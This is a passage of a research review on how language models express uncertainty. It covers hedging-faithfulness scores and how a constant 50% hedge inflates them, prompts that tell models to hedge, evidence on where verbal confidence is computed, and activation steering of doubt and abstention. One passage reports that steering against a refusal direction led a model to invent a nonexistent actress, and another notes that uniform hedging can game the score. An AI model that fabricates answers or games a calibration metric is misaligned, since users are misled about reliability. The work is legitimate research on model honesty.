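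Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a small model on human ratings to do the same job. Its typical error was about 7 points on a scale of 100, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using the 2024 scoring prompt. However, they tested it only on phrases that at least three of five raters scored similarly, and only 1,622 of 10,000 met that standard. The error would probably be larger on hedges that people read differently.

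### The conditional score and its baseline

A simple average of faithfulness over many answers favours confident models. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1 and its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an average confidence of 0.90 on PopQA, so it could score 0.90 there without expressing doubt.

The 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues corrects for this by sorting answers into ten confidence ranges. It averages faithfulness within each range, then gives the ranges equal weight:

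conditional score = (1/10) · Σ_b (average faithfulness in range b)

A model that never hedges now scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness falls steadily from 1 in the highest confidence range to 0 in the lowest. The paper treats 0.5 as the baseline for hedging that ignores confidence.

That baseline is too low for many kinds of hedging. Suppose a model gives every answer the same decisiveness d, and its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. It follows from the definition (though the paper does not derive it) that

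conditional score = 1 − ½ · [d² + (1 − d)²] = 0.5 + d(1 − d)

| Decisiveness of every answer | Conditional score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no hedging) | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 ("probably") | 0.71 |
| 0.5 ("about even") | 0.75 |

A model can therefore raise its score from 0.50 to 0.75 by saying that every answer is 50% likely to be right. If decisiveness (d) varies but is unrelated to confidence, the score is 0.5 plus the average of d(1 − d). That average can't exceed 0.25, so the score can't exceed 0.75. A model with only two phrases, one read as 75% and the other as 25%, would score 0.875 if it used the stronger one whenever more than half its samples agreed.

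The conditional score can rise while the typical answer becomes less faithful. If Gemini 2.0 Flash hedged every PopQA answer at 50%, its conditional score would rise from about 0.50 to 0.75, but its simple average would drop from 0.90 to at most 0.60.

These reference points assume that answers fill all ten ranges evenly, but real answers often don't. Tulu3-8B, an open model, scored 0.14 on a set of science questions, below the 0.25 minimum for evenly filled ranges. Comparisons with 0.50 and 0.75 are therefore approximate.

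### What a plain instruction to hedge achieves

The 2024 experiments tested three Gemini and two GPT models on PopQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Without an instruction to hedge, none of the models expressed uncertainty, and their conditional scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. The researchers then told each model to convey any uncertainty "by precisely hedging this answer".

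On PopQA, Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini model, improved its score from 0.54 to 0.70. GPT-4 gained 0.05, and the smallest Gemini model did not improve. On Natural Questions, no model gained more than 0.05. Adding examples of firm and hedged answers raised GPT-4's PopQA score to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's to 0.53.

Even the gain to 0.70 is weak evidence that the model's hedges match its uncertainty, since a model that said "probably" every time would score about as high. Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence when they plotted the two for two of the best combinations of model, prompt and question set. The models hedged some answers they were sure of and stated others firmly despite giving conflicting answers when asked again. The instruction made them hedge more but did little to make them hedge the answers they were unsure of.

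Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with 19 models and ten datasets, including mathematics, science and common sense. They tried the 2024 sentence and three alternatives, then reported the prompt that worked best for each model on each dataset. These are average conditional scores for some of the models:

| Model | No instruction | Best prompt for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
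| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Tulu3-8B | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The last column is somewhat optimistic, because a developer has to choose the wording before seeing the results.

More demanding wording did not help. One alternative told the model to be faithful to its "GENUINE internal confidence", and another told it to rely solely on its "OWN perception". In a regression over 800 results in the paper's first version, Liu and colleagues found that all four sentences had nearly the same effect. The choice of sentence mattered for individual models, but none was best for all of them.

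The researchers also tested 12 more elaborate strategies on five models and three sets of factual questions. The plain sentence averaged 0.58. Examples with written-out reasoning raised the average to 0.64, and detailed instructions or the promise of a reward for well-matched hedges raised it to about 0.63. With personality traits, the average was 0.57. Each strategy also benefited from selection, because the researchers had tried 5 to 10 wordings of it and kept the best.

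### Prompts about self-awareness

Liu and colleagues propose a method, also called MetaFaith, that uses metacognitive prompts, which direct the model's attention to its own thinking. The most successful version describes the model as highly aware of its own confidence and adds examples of hedging phrases. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 20 such prompts, and the researchers put each one in the standing instructions a model receives before the question.

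The metacognitive prompts raised the average conditional score by as much as 0.30 over no instruction and 0.24 over the plain hedging sentence. The largest relative improvement was 61%. Results varied little among the 20 prompts, and accuracy stayed close to its level with the plain sentence. The models declined about 1% of questions with no instruction, 7% with the plain sentence and 2% with the metacognitive prompts. With the metacognitive prompts, they gave hedged answers where the plain sentence had often led them to decline.

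The models' confidence hardly changed. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini's average agreement with itself was 0.74 under all three conditions. The higher scores therefore came from changes in wording, which a test of hedging should measure, and not from more consistent answers.

To see whether the language about self-awareness mattered, Liu and colleagues removed it from the prompts and kept the examples of hedges. These are the conditional scores on PopQA, averaged here over the prompts from both writers:

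| Model | Plain sentence | Examples of hedges only | Full metacognitive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The language about self-awareness helped all four models, but the examples alone account for between half and four fifths of the gain. The published version describes the gains from such reduced prompts as unsystematic across models. The models may already have had a usable signal of their own uncertainty and mainly lacked the words to express it. Or the examples may have made them hedge more often and more strongly, which raises this score whether or not the hedges are on the answers the model is uncertain about.

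No score in the table exceeds 0.75, which a model could get by hedging every answer at 50%, so the scores alone can't rule out indiscriminate hedging. But a model that hedged a random half of its answers at 50% and stated the rest firmly would get only 0.625. If GPT-4o mini reached 0.75 with a mixture of firm and hedged answers, as seems likely, its hedges must have followed its confidence to some extent. The evidence favours a real improvement, although probably a smaller one than 61% suggests.

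Human raters also preferred responses from the metacognitive prompts to those from the plain hedging sentence 83% of the time, excluding ties, and they agreed closely with one another. This is good evidence that the responses were more helpful, but indirect evidence about faithfulness, because people may prefer well-phrased hedges even when the hedges don't match the model's uncertainty.

### Methods that aim at accuracy

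Liu and colleagues report that methods designed to make confidence match accuracy can harm faithfulness. They added three such methods to the plain hedging sentence. With GPT-5 mini on PopQA, the conditional score was 0.51 with the hedging sentence alone. Adding temperature scaling, which rescales confidence using graded answers, raised the score to 0.57. Adding SAR, which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for meaning, lowered it to 0.14, and adding FaR, which asks the model for relevant facts and reflection before it answers, lowered it to 0.22.

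These results are less alarming than they look. SAR replaced the confidence score in the faithfulness formula with a lower one but did not change how firmly the answers were worded, so the same hedges scored as less faithful. Temperature scaling also changed the confidence estimate. FaR made the answers themselves more decisive, but its test measured confidence with P(True) instead of agreement among samples.

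The choice of standard greatly affects scores even without these methods. With the plain sentence on PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 when confidence was measured by agreement among samples, 0.41 with P(True) and 0.36 with the model's stated number. Liu and colleagues say they left the other measures out of their main experiments because they aligned poorly with decisiveness. Sampling is also a reasonable choice on other grounds, but choosing a standard partly because it agrees with hedges will make the hedges look more faithful.

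### Hedges as a signal of correctness

Users mostly want to know whether an answer is right, and Tao and colleagues tested hedges directly against correctness. They conclude that carefully designed prompts make hedges competitive with other signals of confidence. Their prompt is in fact the 2024 sentence, almost word for word. With it, both ECE and AUROC improved in all 18 combinations of model and question set. These are some of the results on SimpleQA, a hard set of factual questions:

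| Model | ECE, no instruction | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, told to hedge | AUROC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

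With the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's hedges became far more informative than the confidence numbers it stated, while GPT-5 barely responded. GPT-5's hedges improved substantially when it could reason at moderate length before answering. Across models on SimpleQA, hedges performed almost as well as a method based on repeated sampling and used a fraction of the compute. On the two easier datasets, sampling had the higher AUROC in five of six comparisons.

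Tao and colleagues include abstentions in the AUROC with a confidence of zero, probably as wrong answers, since they can't count as right ones. This scoring can raise the AUROC even when a model abstains at random, which weakens what would otherwise be some of the best evidence that an instruction to hedge improves discrimination. If the model from the first section, which gets 60 of 100 questions right, words all its answers identically, its AUROC is 0.5. If it then declines 20 questions at random, it is left with 48 right answers, 32 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, and its AUROC rises to (20 + 16) / 52, or about 0.69.

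Both earlier studies found that telling models to hedge makes them abstain more. Some of the rise in AUROC may therefore come from extra abstentions, which need not be well chosen. ECE excludes abstentions, but it can fall just because an overconfident model expresses less confidence in every answer. The gains are consistent enough that the hedges probably contain some information. The size of the gains is much less certain, and AUROC on the answered questions alone would give a better estimate.

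### Whether each phrase has a stable meaning

All these scores depend on how people read hedges. A model might use "perhaps" for answers it gives almost every time it is asked the same question. A human judge would consider that hedge unfaithful, but it would still be informative to anyone who had learned the model's habit. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models on 11 datasets.

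For each model and dataset, they averaged the model's confidence in all the sentences containing a given phrase, again measuring confidence by agreement among samples. They then used this average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrase. On the same dataset, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. On other datasets, they were off by 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so someone who learned what its phrases meant on one kind of question would often misread them on another.

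The phrases also indicated similar levels of confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the phrases' average confidence was only 8% to 29% of its mean. Liu and Cohan point out that a narrow range of confidence doesn't explain this, since the confidence of individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1. But answers could cover that whole range and still mostly have high confidence. If a model answered nearly every question consistently and only a few inconsistently, most of its phrases would have a high average.

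The order of the phrases looked more stable, but partly because the researchers had counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. For 11 of the 13 models, the correlation between rankings on different datasets was at least 0.68. When the researchers left out unhedged answers, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it held steady for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, the difference between a hedged answer and an unhedged one is more dependable than the difference between "probably" and "possibly". A developer may do better to ask a model for one clear warning than for several degrees of doubt.

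### The argument for hedging instead of abstaining

Despite these weak results, the 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues argues that faithful hedging is a better goal than eliminating errors. Its argument has four main premises:

1. A model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones only moderately well.
2. Abstaining until errors are rare therefore costs many right answers.
3. An error with an honest hedge does less damage than a confident one, so the model can keep answering.
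4. A model can match its hedges to its own uncertainty, because this requires no knowledge of the outside world.

The limit on discrimination describes published results well. One method based on repeated sampling averaged an AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and GPT-4o mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on facts in biographies. The paper presents the claim that this limit is fundamental as a conjecture. A critic could reply that models represent the truth internally and that researchers need better probes to find it. Yona and colleagues doubt that one such representation covers every obscure fact, because probes transfer poorly. They also cite an experiment in which models learned through training to confess deliberate violations of safety rules but not to report their hallucinations.

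The premise that abstaining loses many right answers comes from the simulation in the first section, where cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant losing 52% of the right answers. A rough check with two bell curves of equal width and the same AUROC of 0.71 gives the same figure if the 5% is a share of all questions. Out of 100 questions, the model would then answer 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly and decline the other 59, so about 12% of the answers it gave would still be wrong. Lowering that share to 5% would mean losing more than 90% of the right answers under the same assumptions, so the premise, if anything, understates the loss.

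If the model hedges on those 59 questions instead of declining them, the user gets the 39 right answers that abstention would have withheld, along with 20 wrong ones. The hedged answers are right about two thirds of the time, which is often worth having. But the total number of errors is back to 25, and the 20 hedged errors are still errors even if only confident ones count as hallucinations. OpenAI ranks a hedged right answer above no answer and a hedged wrong answer below it, so whether hedging is better than declining depends on the stakes.

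The benefit of hedging also depends on readers checking the hedged answers. Readers who ignore every hedged answer lose the correct ones too, as they would if the model had abstained, while those who accept every one accept all 20 errors. Yona and colleagues add that a model with a search engine could do the checking itself, using its uncertainty to decide when to search.

Faithful hedging is feasible in principle. A developer could write software that asks a question 20 times and adds a hedge based on how often the answers agree, using about 20 times the computation. But this doesn't show that a model can do the same within a single response. Yona and colleagues argue that confidence is computable from the model's weights, but the model still has to use that information when it chooses its words. They consider metacognitive prompts, further training and steering internal activations promising,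 though the evidence on prompts so far supports only partial success.

Even a faithful hedge can mislead users if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated. In the paper's example, a model has 60% confidence in a group of answers, and 60% of them are right "if the confidence is well-calibrated", which faithfulness doesn't guarantee. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an average confidence of 0.77 on SimpleQA, whose makers chose questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. If Gemini was right much less often than that, perfectly faithful hedges would still have made it sound too sure. Yona and colleagues accept that confident mistakes will remain and say that only more knowledge can remove them. Faithful hedging lets a model give correct answers that it would withhold by abstaining, but its value to a user is still limited by how well the model's uncertainty predicts its errors.

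### Telling faithful hedging from a learned style

Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn the style of faithful hedging without any access to its own uncertainty. For example, it might hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure name. Models tend to contradict themselves more on obscure subjects, so these hedges would match the model's confidence fairly well. The judge uses only the wording of the answer and whether the samples agree, which isn't enough to determine why the model hedged.

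The scores above can't even rule out that the model hedges every answer a little. An evaluator could test this by shuffling the hedges among a model's answers and recalculating the conditional score. If the score hardly falls, the original came from how much the model hedged, not from which answers it hedged.

A model that follows a rule of hedging on obscure names would still pass a shuffling test, because its answers about those names are less certain. An evaluator could detect such a rule by comparing the model's hedges with another model's confidence on the same questions. If the hedges match the second model's uncertainty as well as they match the first model's, they probably reflect how hard the questions look. Yona and colleagues mention comparing models as one possible approach, along with planting a concept in a model's activations to see whether it can report the change.

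A model that follows a rule of hedging on obscure subjects, rather than its own uncertainty, will hedge an obscure fact it knows well. It will also state a detail about a famous person firmly, even if it gives a different version each time someone asks. For everyday questions, a reader may not care which of the two the model follows, since a warning about obscure subjects is useful in itself.

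## What produces a model's statement of confidence

A model that states 90% confidence in an answer appears to be reporting an estimate of its chance of being right. If so, an instruction to be honest about uncertainty might lead it to report that estimate more accurately. But the number may also reflect something else, such as how likely the model is to stick to its answer. In that case, the instruction could lower the number without making it a better guide to which answers are wrong.

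### Two accounts of stated confidence

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, sets out two possibilities. On the evidence account, stated confidence C is a noisy reading of the evidence T that the answer is right:

C = T + noise

On the readiness account, C also contains a readiness D to commit to the answer, which has nothing to do with whether the answer is right:

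C = T + D

Under both accounts, the model withholds its answer when C falls below a threshold.

If stated confidence is a noisy reading of the evidence, better prompt wording might reduce the noise, so that the numbers separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly. If it partly reflects the model's readiness to express confidence, telling the model to "be cautious" may only lower that readiness for every answer, which changes the criterion without changing sensitivity.

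*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) proposes an alternative to both explanations. For the models and task it studied, it describes stated confidence as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible, not a graded assessment of the reasoning behind it. Such a check would miss any error that leads to a plausible answer.

### Where the model computes its confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a study from Google DeepMind, examines whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it or beforehand. The main experiments give trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. The prompt contains a question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to choose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

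The test works because a token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The line break comes before the request, so its activations can't depend on the request. If they still affect the rating, Gemma must have begun to evaluate the answer before the request.

The researchers tested this with mean ablation. They ran the model as usual, but at one token and one layer they overwrote the activations with an average from 100 other questions, half with high ratings and half with low ones. The average contains nothing specific to the current question, so if the rating changes, the model was using what it had stored at that spot. Overwriting the line break disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. Overwriting the last token before the rating disrupted them only from about layer 30 onward, and overwriting the token just after the line break had no effect.

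The researchers also copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. When they copied them from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, Gemma's confidence rating fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. The rating changed less when they swapped activations between two high-confidence questions, so the activations there seem to contain information about confidence and not just the content of the answer.

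In a shorter prompt, the researchers blocked the last token from reading the line break, and about 21% of the ratings changed. Blocking it from reading the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking it from reading an irrelevant token. Gemma therefore seems to retrieve a stored evaluation instead of making a new one. But most ratings stayed the same under every block, so there must be other routes, and the researchers describe retrieval as the dominant route, not the only one.

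The study didn't test this, but its findings imply that an instruction placed after the answer, such as "now rate your confidence honestly", can't change the evaluation the model has already stored, only what the model does next. An instruction placed before the question, where developers usually put it, could also affect the stored evaluation.

The stored evaluation contains more than token confidence. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained up to another 38%. The study interprets this as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence was no better at spotting errors, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average token probability. Some of the extra variation may have little to do with correctness. The study cites earlier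 work in which simply choosing an answer made models more confident in it.

### Answering first and deciding later whether to commit

Kumaran, who also led the DeepMind study, then tested what this extra part predicts. The design comes from experiments in which a rodent makes a choice and then either waits for a reward or gives up. The model goes through three steps, each in a separate prompt:

1. It answers a multiple-choice question.
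2. It sees the question and its answer, and rates its confidence.
3. It sees the question and its answer again, and decides whether to show the answer to a user or abstain.

The request for a rating does not mention the later decision. Kumaran can therefore ask whether the rating is better at predicting the decision or at predicting whether the answer is right:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

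The main test used GPT-4o, two Gemma models and a Qwen model on two sets of questions, giving eight combinations of model and question set. Kumaran had the models state their confidence both as one of ten verbal classes and as a number from 0 to 100. For comparison, he took the token probability of the chosen option and calibrated it on separate questions.

| Confidence score | AUROC for correctness | Median gap | Combinations with a gap above 0.05 |
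|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal classes | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 | 7 of 8 |
| Numbers from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 | 6 of 7 |
| Calibrated token confidence | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 | 2 of 8 |

(One combination is missing for the numbers because the model gave 100 more than 98% of the time.)

Stated confidence predicted what the model would do much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while token confidence predicted both about equally well. In four reasoning models, verbal confidence classes predicted the model's actions better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median gap of +0.16. Token confidence is a weaker standard of comparison for these models because their answer is often already determined when they write it. In four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare stated and token confidence, stated confidence predicted correctness better.

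The prompt for the final decision contained a short instruction to be careful, including the phrase "It's better to be safe than sorry". When Kumaran removed this instruction, the models abstained less overall, but the gap for stated confidence remained. The test can't show whether a cautious instruction changes stated confidence, because the ratings came from a separate prompt that didn't contain it.

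### Stated confidence after removing token confidence

Kumaran points out that both accounts lead to a gap between how well a model's ratings predict abstention and how well they predict correctness. The gap therefore doesn't show which account is right. For example, if a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, no matter how poorly they predict correctness.

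To separate them, he uses token confidence as a stand-in for the evidence T. He fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token confidence, and keeps the difference:

residual = stated confidence − (a + b · token confidence)

If the line predicts a stated confidence of 70% for an answer and the model states 90%, the residual is 20 points. These residuals predicted abstention in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted correctness only at about chance (median AUROC 0.49). When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from token confidence, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

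Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate readiness to commit. He argues that on the evidence account, the residual would be noise and would predict neither abstention nor correctness. But this doesn't follow from his definition, in which the model abstains when C falls below a threshold. C includes the noise, so noise that lowers a rating also makes the model more likely to abstain. If T and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance and the model abstains half the time, the noise alone predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.5. (These figures are calculated from the definition, not reported in the paper.) The evidence account can therefore produce the same pattern as the readiness account.

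We can still learn something about the noise from the residuals. The rating and the decision came from separate prompts, so whatever they share must be a stable feature of how the model treats that question and answer, not an accident of one reply. That feature could be readiness to commit or a persistent misjudgment. For example, a model that overrates its answers about familiar-sounding subjects would give those answers high ratings and also stand by them. Kumaran notes that a model's subjective estimate can be badly wrong and still count as confidence.

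The two readings have much the same consequence for someone writing an instruction. In these models, the part of stated confidence that token confidence doesn't explain carried almost no information about correctness. An instruction that only raises or lowers this part will make the model sound more or less cautious without improving its discrimination.

Kumaran found a similar split inside Gemma 4 31B. He trained probes on the activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt about abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with only about 0.66. The two directions were almost exactly at right angles (their cosine similarity was −0.01, where 0 is a right angle). The abstention probe reached only 0.68 at the end of the question, before the answer, so most of this signal appears once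 the model has answered.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 is less dramatic than it looks. One would expect activations to predict the model's decision better than they predict whether the answer is correct, even in a model that tried to judge correctness and often got it wrong. The model computes its decision without randomness from the same question and answer, while correctness depends on facts that the model may not have.

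Finally, Kumaran tested whether the signal affects the decision. He took the average activations for the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence, subtracted the average for the 100 with the lowest, and removed the part that overlapped with a similar difference for token confidence. He then added the result to Gemma 4's activations as it decided whether to commit to an answer. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect in the other direction, perhaps because the model initially abstained on only about 15% of questions. The part specific to token confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so both seem to affect the decision.

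### Accuracy and stated confidence in different directions

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models contain good information about their own accuracy, but their stated confidence doesn't reflect it. They tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with three kinds of prompt: one to solve a problem, one to rate confidence without solving the problem, and a joint prompt to do both.

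Researchers measured a model's accuracy on each question by sampling 50 answers and taking the share that was right. They then trained linear probes to predict this share, and the model's stated confidence, from the activations. In a Qwen model, the probes explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions (R² of 0.55 and 0.85). The activations thus contained a good deal of information about accuracy even when the prompt did not mention confidence.

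The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. This is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. As a stronger check, Miao and Ungar found ten directions that predict accuracy and removed them all from the activations. The probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its R². When they instead removed directions that predict stated confidence, the probe for accuracy kept 72% to 96%. The model seems to store the two quantities largely separately, although some correlation between them remained.

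If stated confidence barely draws on the information about accuracy, a better instruction might get the model to use more of it, or it might only push the model along the direction for stated confidence. Miao and Ungar's materials show how easy it is to shift stated confidence this way. To collect a wide range of ratings, they added different notes to the request for confidence. After a pilot with the Qwen model, they set the target range at 95% to 100% with no note, and at 10% to 20% with a note telling the model that it was "extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities" and should usually stay below 20.

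They then built their steering direction by comparing high and low ratings of the same question under different notes, so the direction probably captures, at least in part, whether the model was given a note urging humility. Adding or subtracting it moved stated confidence up or down on all four sets of questions.

### A request for both an answer and a rating

Miao and Ungar also report that asking for a solution and a rating together changes how the confidence and accuracy directions relate. For each prompt, they calculated the difference in average activations between high and low confidence, and between high and low accuracy. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the two differences pointed weakly the same way in later layers, with a cosine similarity of up to +0.26. With the joint prompt, they pointed in opposing directions in every layer, with a similarity as low as −0.63.

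They call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the effort of solving a problem interferes with judging it. Their prompts make this explanation doubtful. The joint prompt tells the model to rate its confidence before solving the problem, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could contaminate the rating. The change must come from the request itself, or from the different words at the end of the two prompts.

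Changing what the prompt asked for, while keeping the problem fixed, altered the relation between accuracy and confidence inside the model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a prompt affects only the final step of putting confidence into words.

### Steering the stated number towards a probe's estimate

To correct stated confidence, Miao and Ungar use two stages. A probe first estimates the chance of a right answer from the activations, and they adjust its estimates using graded answers. They then ask the model for its confidence in a separate run and push it along the confidence direction, choosing the strength for each question so that the stated number should match the estimate. These are the results on mathematics problems, with ECE in percentage points:

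| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, SteerConf | ECE, after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

SteerConf is an earlier method that uses only prompts. It collects a model's confidence scores under wordings that range from cautious to confident, then combines the scores. It helped Mistral and Qwen but made Llama's calibration much worse.

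Steering clearly gave the best calibration, but this result doesn't show that the models can calibrate themselves. The useful information comes from a probe trained on graded answers, and steering makes the model's stated confidence match the probe's estimate. A program that printed the estimate directly should do about as well. The table also gives no measure of discrimination, so some of the improvement may come only from moving the average stated confidence.

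### Directions that control hedging and abstention

The same kind of steering can change how much doubt a model expresses in words. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) sorted questions by how much doubt a model expressed in its answers. They averaged the activations at the end of the questions in the most and least doubtful groups, and the difference between the two averages gave a single direction. Adding this direction to the activations made the models express more doubt and subtracting it made them express less, including on question sets that hadn't been used to find it.

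They compared this expressed doubt with semantic entropy, a measure of intrinsic uncertainty:

semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers with meaning k. It is zero when every answer means the same thing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy was 0.59 on familiar trivia but only 0.05 on the more obscure questions of PopQA, where this model's wording was therefore a poor guide to its intrinsic uncertainty.

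Ji and colleagues then added the direction to answers that a detector had flagged as likely errors, more strongly when semantic entropy exceeded the doubt the model expressed. The figures are percentages of all questions, averaged over three sets:

| Model | Confident false answers | All false answers | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
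| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

For the smaller Llama model, about two thirds of the drop in confident false answers came from extra refusals, and the rest came from answers that were still false but now hedged. Of the 8.8 extra refusals per 100 questions, 6.7 replaced false answers and 2.1 replaced correct ones, whereas refusing at random would have replaced a false answer only 40% of the time. This targeting came from the detector and from measuring semantic entropy over many samples, while the direction for doubt only supplied the means of expressing it.

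On familiar trivia, however, adding a random direction to the same answers lowered the smaller Llama model's rate of confident false answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, nearly as much as the direction for doubt, which lowered it to 19.0%. On the two harder sets, the direction for doubt did much better than a random one.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for directions in model activations that correspond to three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. They wrote pairs of questions that differed as little as possible. For missing knowledge, for example, they paired a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with one about an invented novel. The difference in average activations over 64 such pairs gave one direction for each reason.

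Adding a direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, made it abstain more, and subtracting the direction made it abstain less. Adding it also made the model decline more questions it should have answered. In signal detection terms, hits and false alarms rose together, as a lower criterion for abstaining would produce. Itai and colleagues graded only whether the model abstained, not whether its answers were right, so we can't tell from their figures whether sensitivity also changed.

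The three directions overlapped slightly, with cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19, and steering along one could affect behavior tied to another. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model no longer admitted that it didn't know a fictional character and instead invented an actress who had supposedly played her. An instruction that makes a model less inclined to refuse harmful requests might therefore also make it less likely to admit ignorance, though they tested steering, not instructions.

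### Post-training and the step from activations to answer

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked whether it changes what a model represents or how the model turns its representations into an answer, a step often called the readout. He compared six open base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether German texts came from a person or an AI.

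Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers didn't, and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse, lowering their d′ by 0.34 on average. But it improved the answers for true and false statements that contained negations. Probes could tell these statements apart almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use that information in their answers, and post-training corrected this.

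These tasks concern authorship and truth, not confidence, so they provide little direct evidence about why assistants sound so sure. Miao and Ungar provide more direct evidence by showing that steering along confidence directions found in base models also changed the stated confidence of the post-trained versions. Strong steering one way lowered Llama's average stated confidence from 88% to 11%, and strong steering the other way raised it to 96%. The direction therefore survives post-training, even though post-trained models tend to be more overconfident.

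Laubrock's results also show that a readout can have faults other than a badly placed threshold. If a model ranks texts in reverse order, moving the threshold won't correct the ranking. An instruction that makes such a model more cautious would lead it to abstain on the wrong cases.

### Whether an instruction changes only the readout

These studies invite a simple conclusion. The model contains information about its accuracy, its stated confidence comes from somewhere else, and an instruction to admit ignorance changes only the statement. The conclusion rests on three premises:

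1. Activations contain information about correctness that stated confidence leaves out.
2. Stated confidence can change on its own, without a change in that information.
3. An instruction to admit ignorance does change it in that way.

The evidence for the first premise is good for small models but mixed for larger ones. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran's probe predicted correctness no better than token confidence combined with the two kinds of stated confidence. Stated confidence could still improve by drawing on the same evidence as token confidence, but the probe gave little evidence of hidden knowledge beyond that. Steering supports the second premise because it directly changes stated confidence, hedging and abstention. However, researchers choose where in the model to steer, whereas an instruction is text that the model processes from the first layer on.

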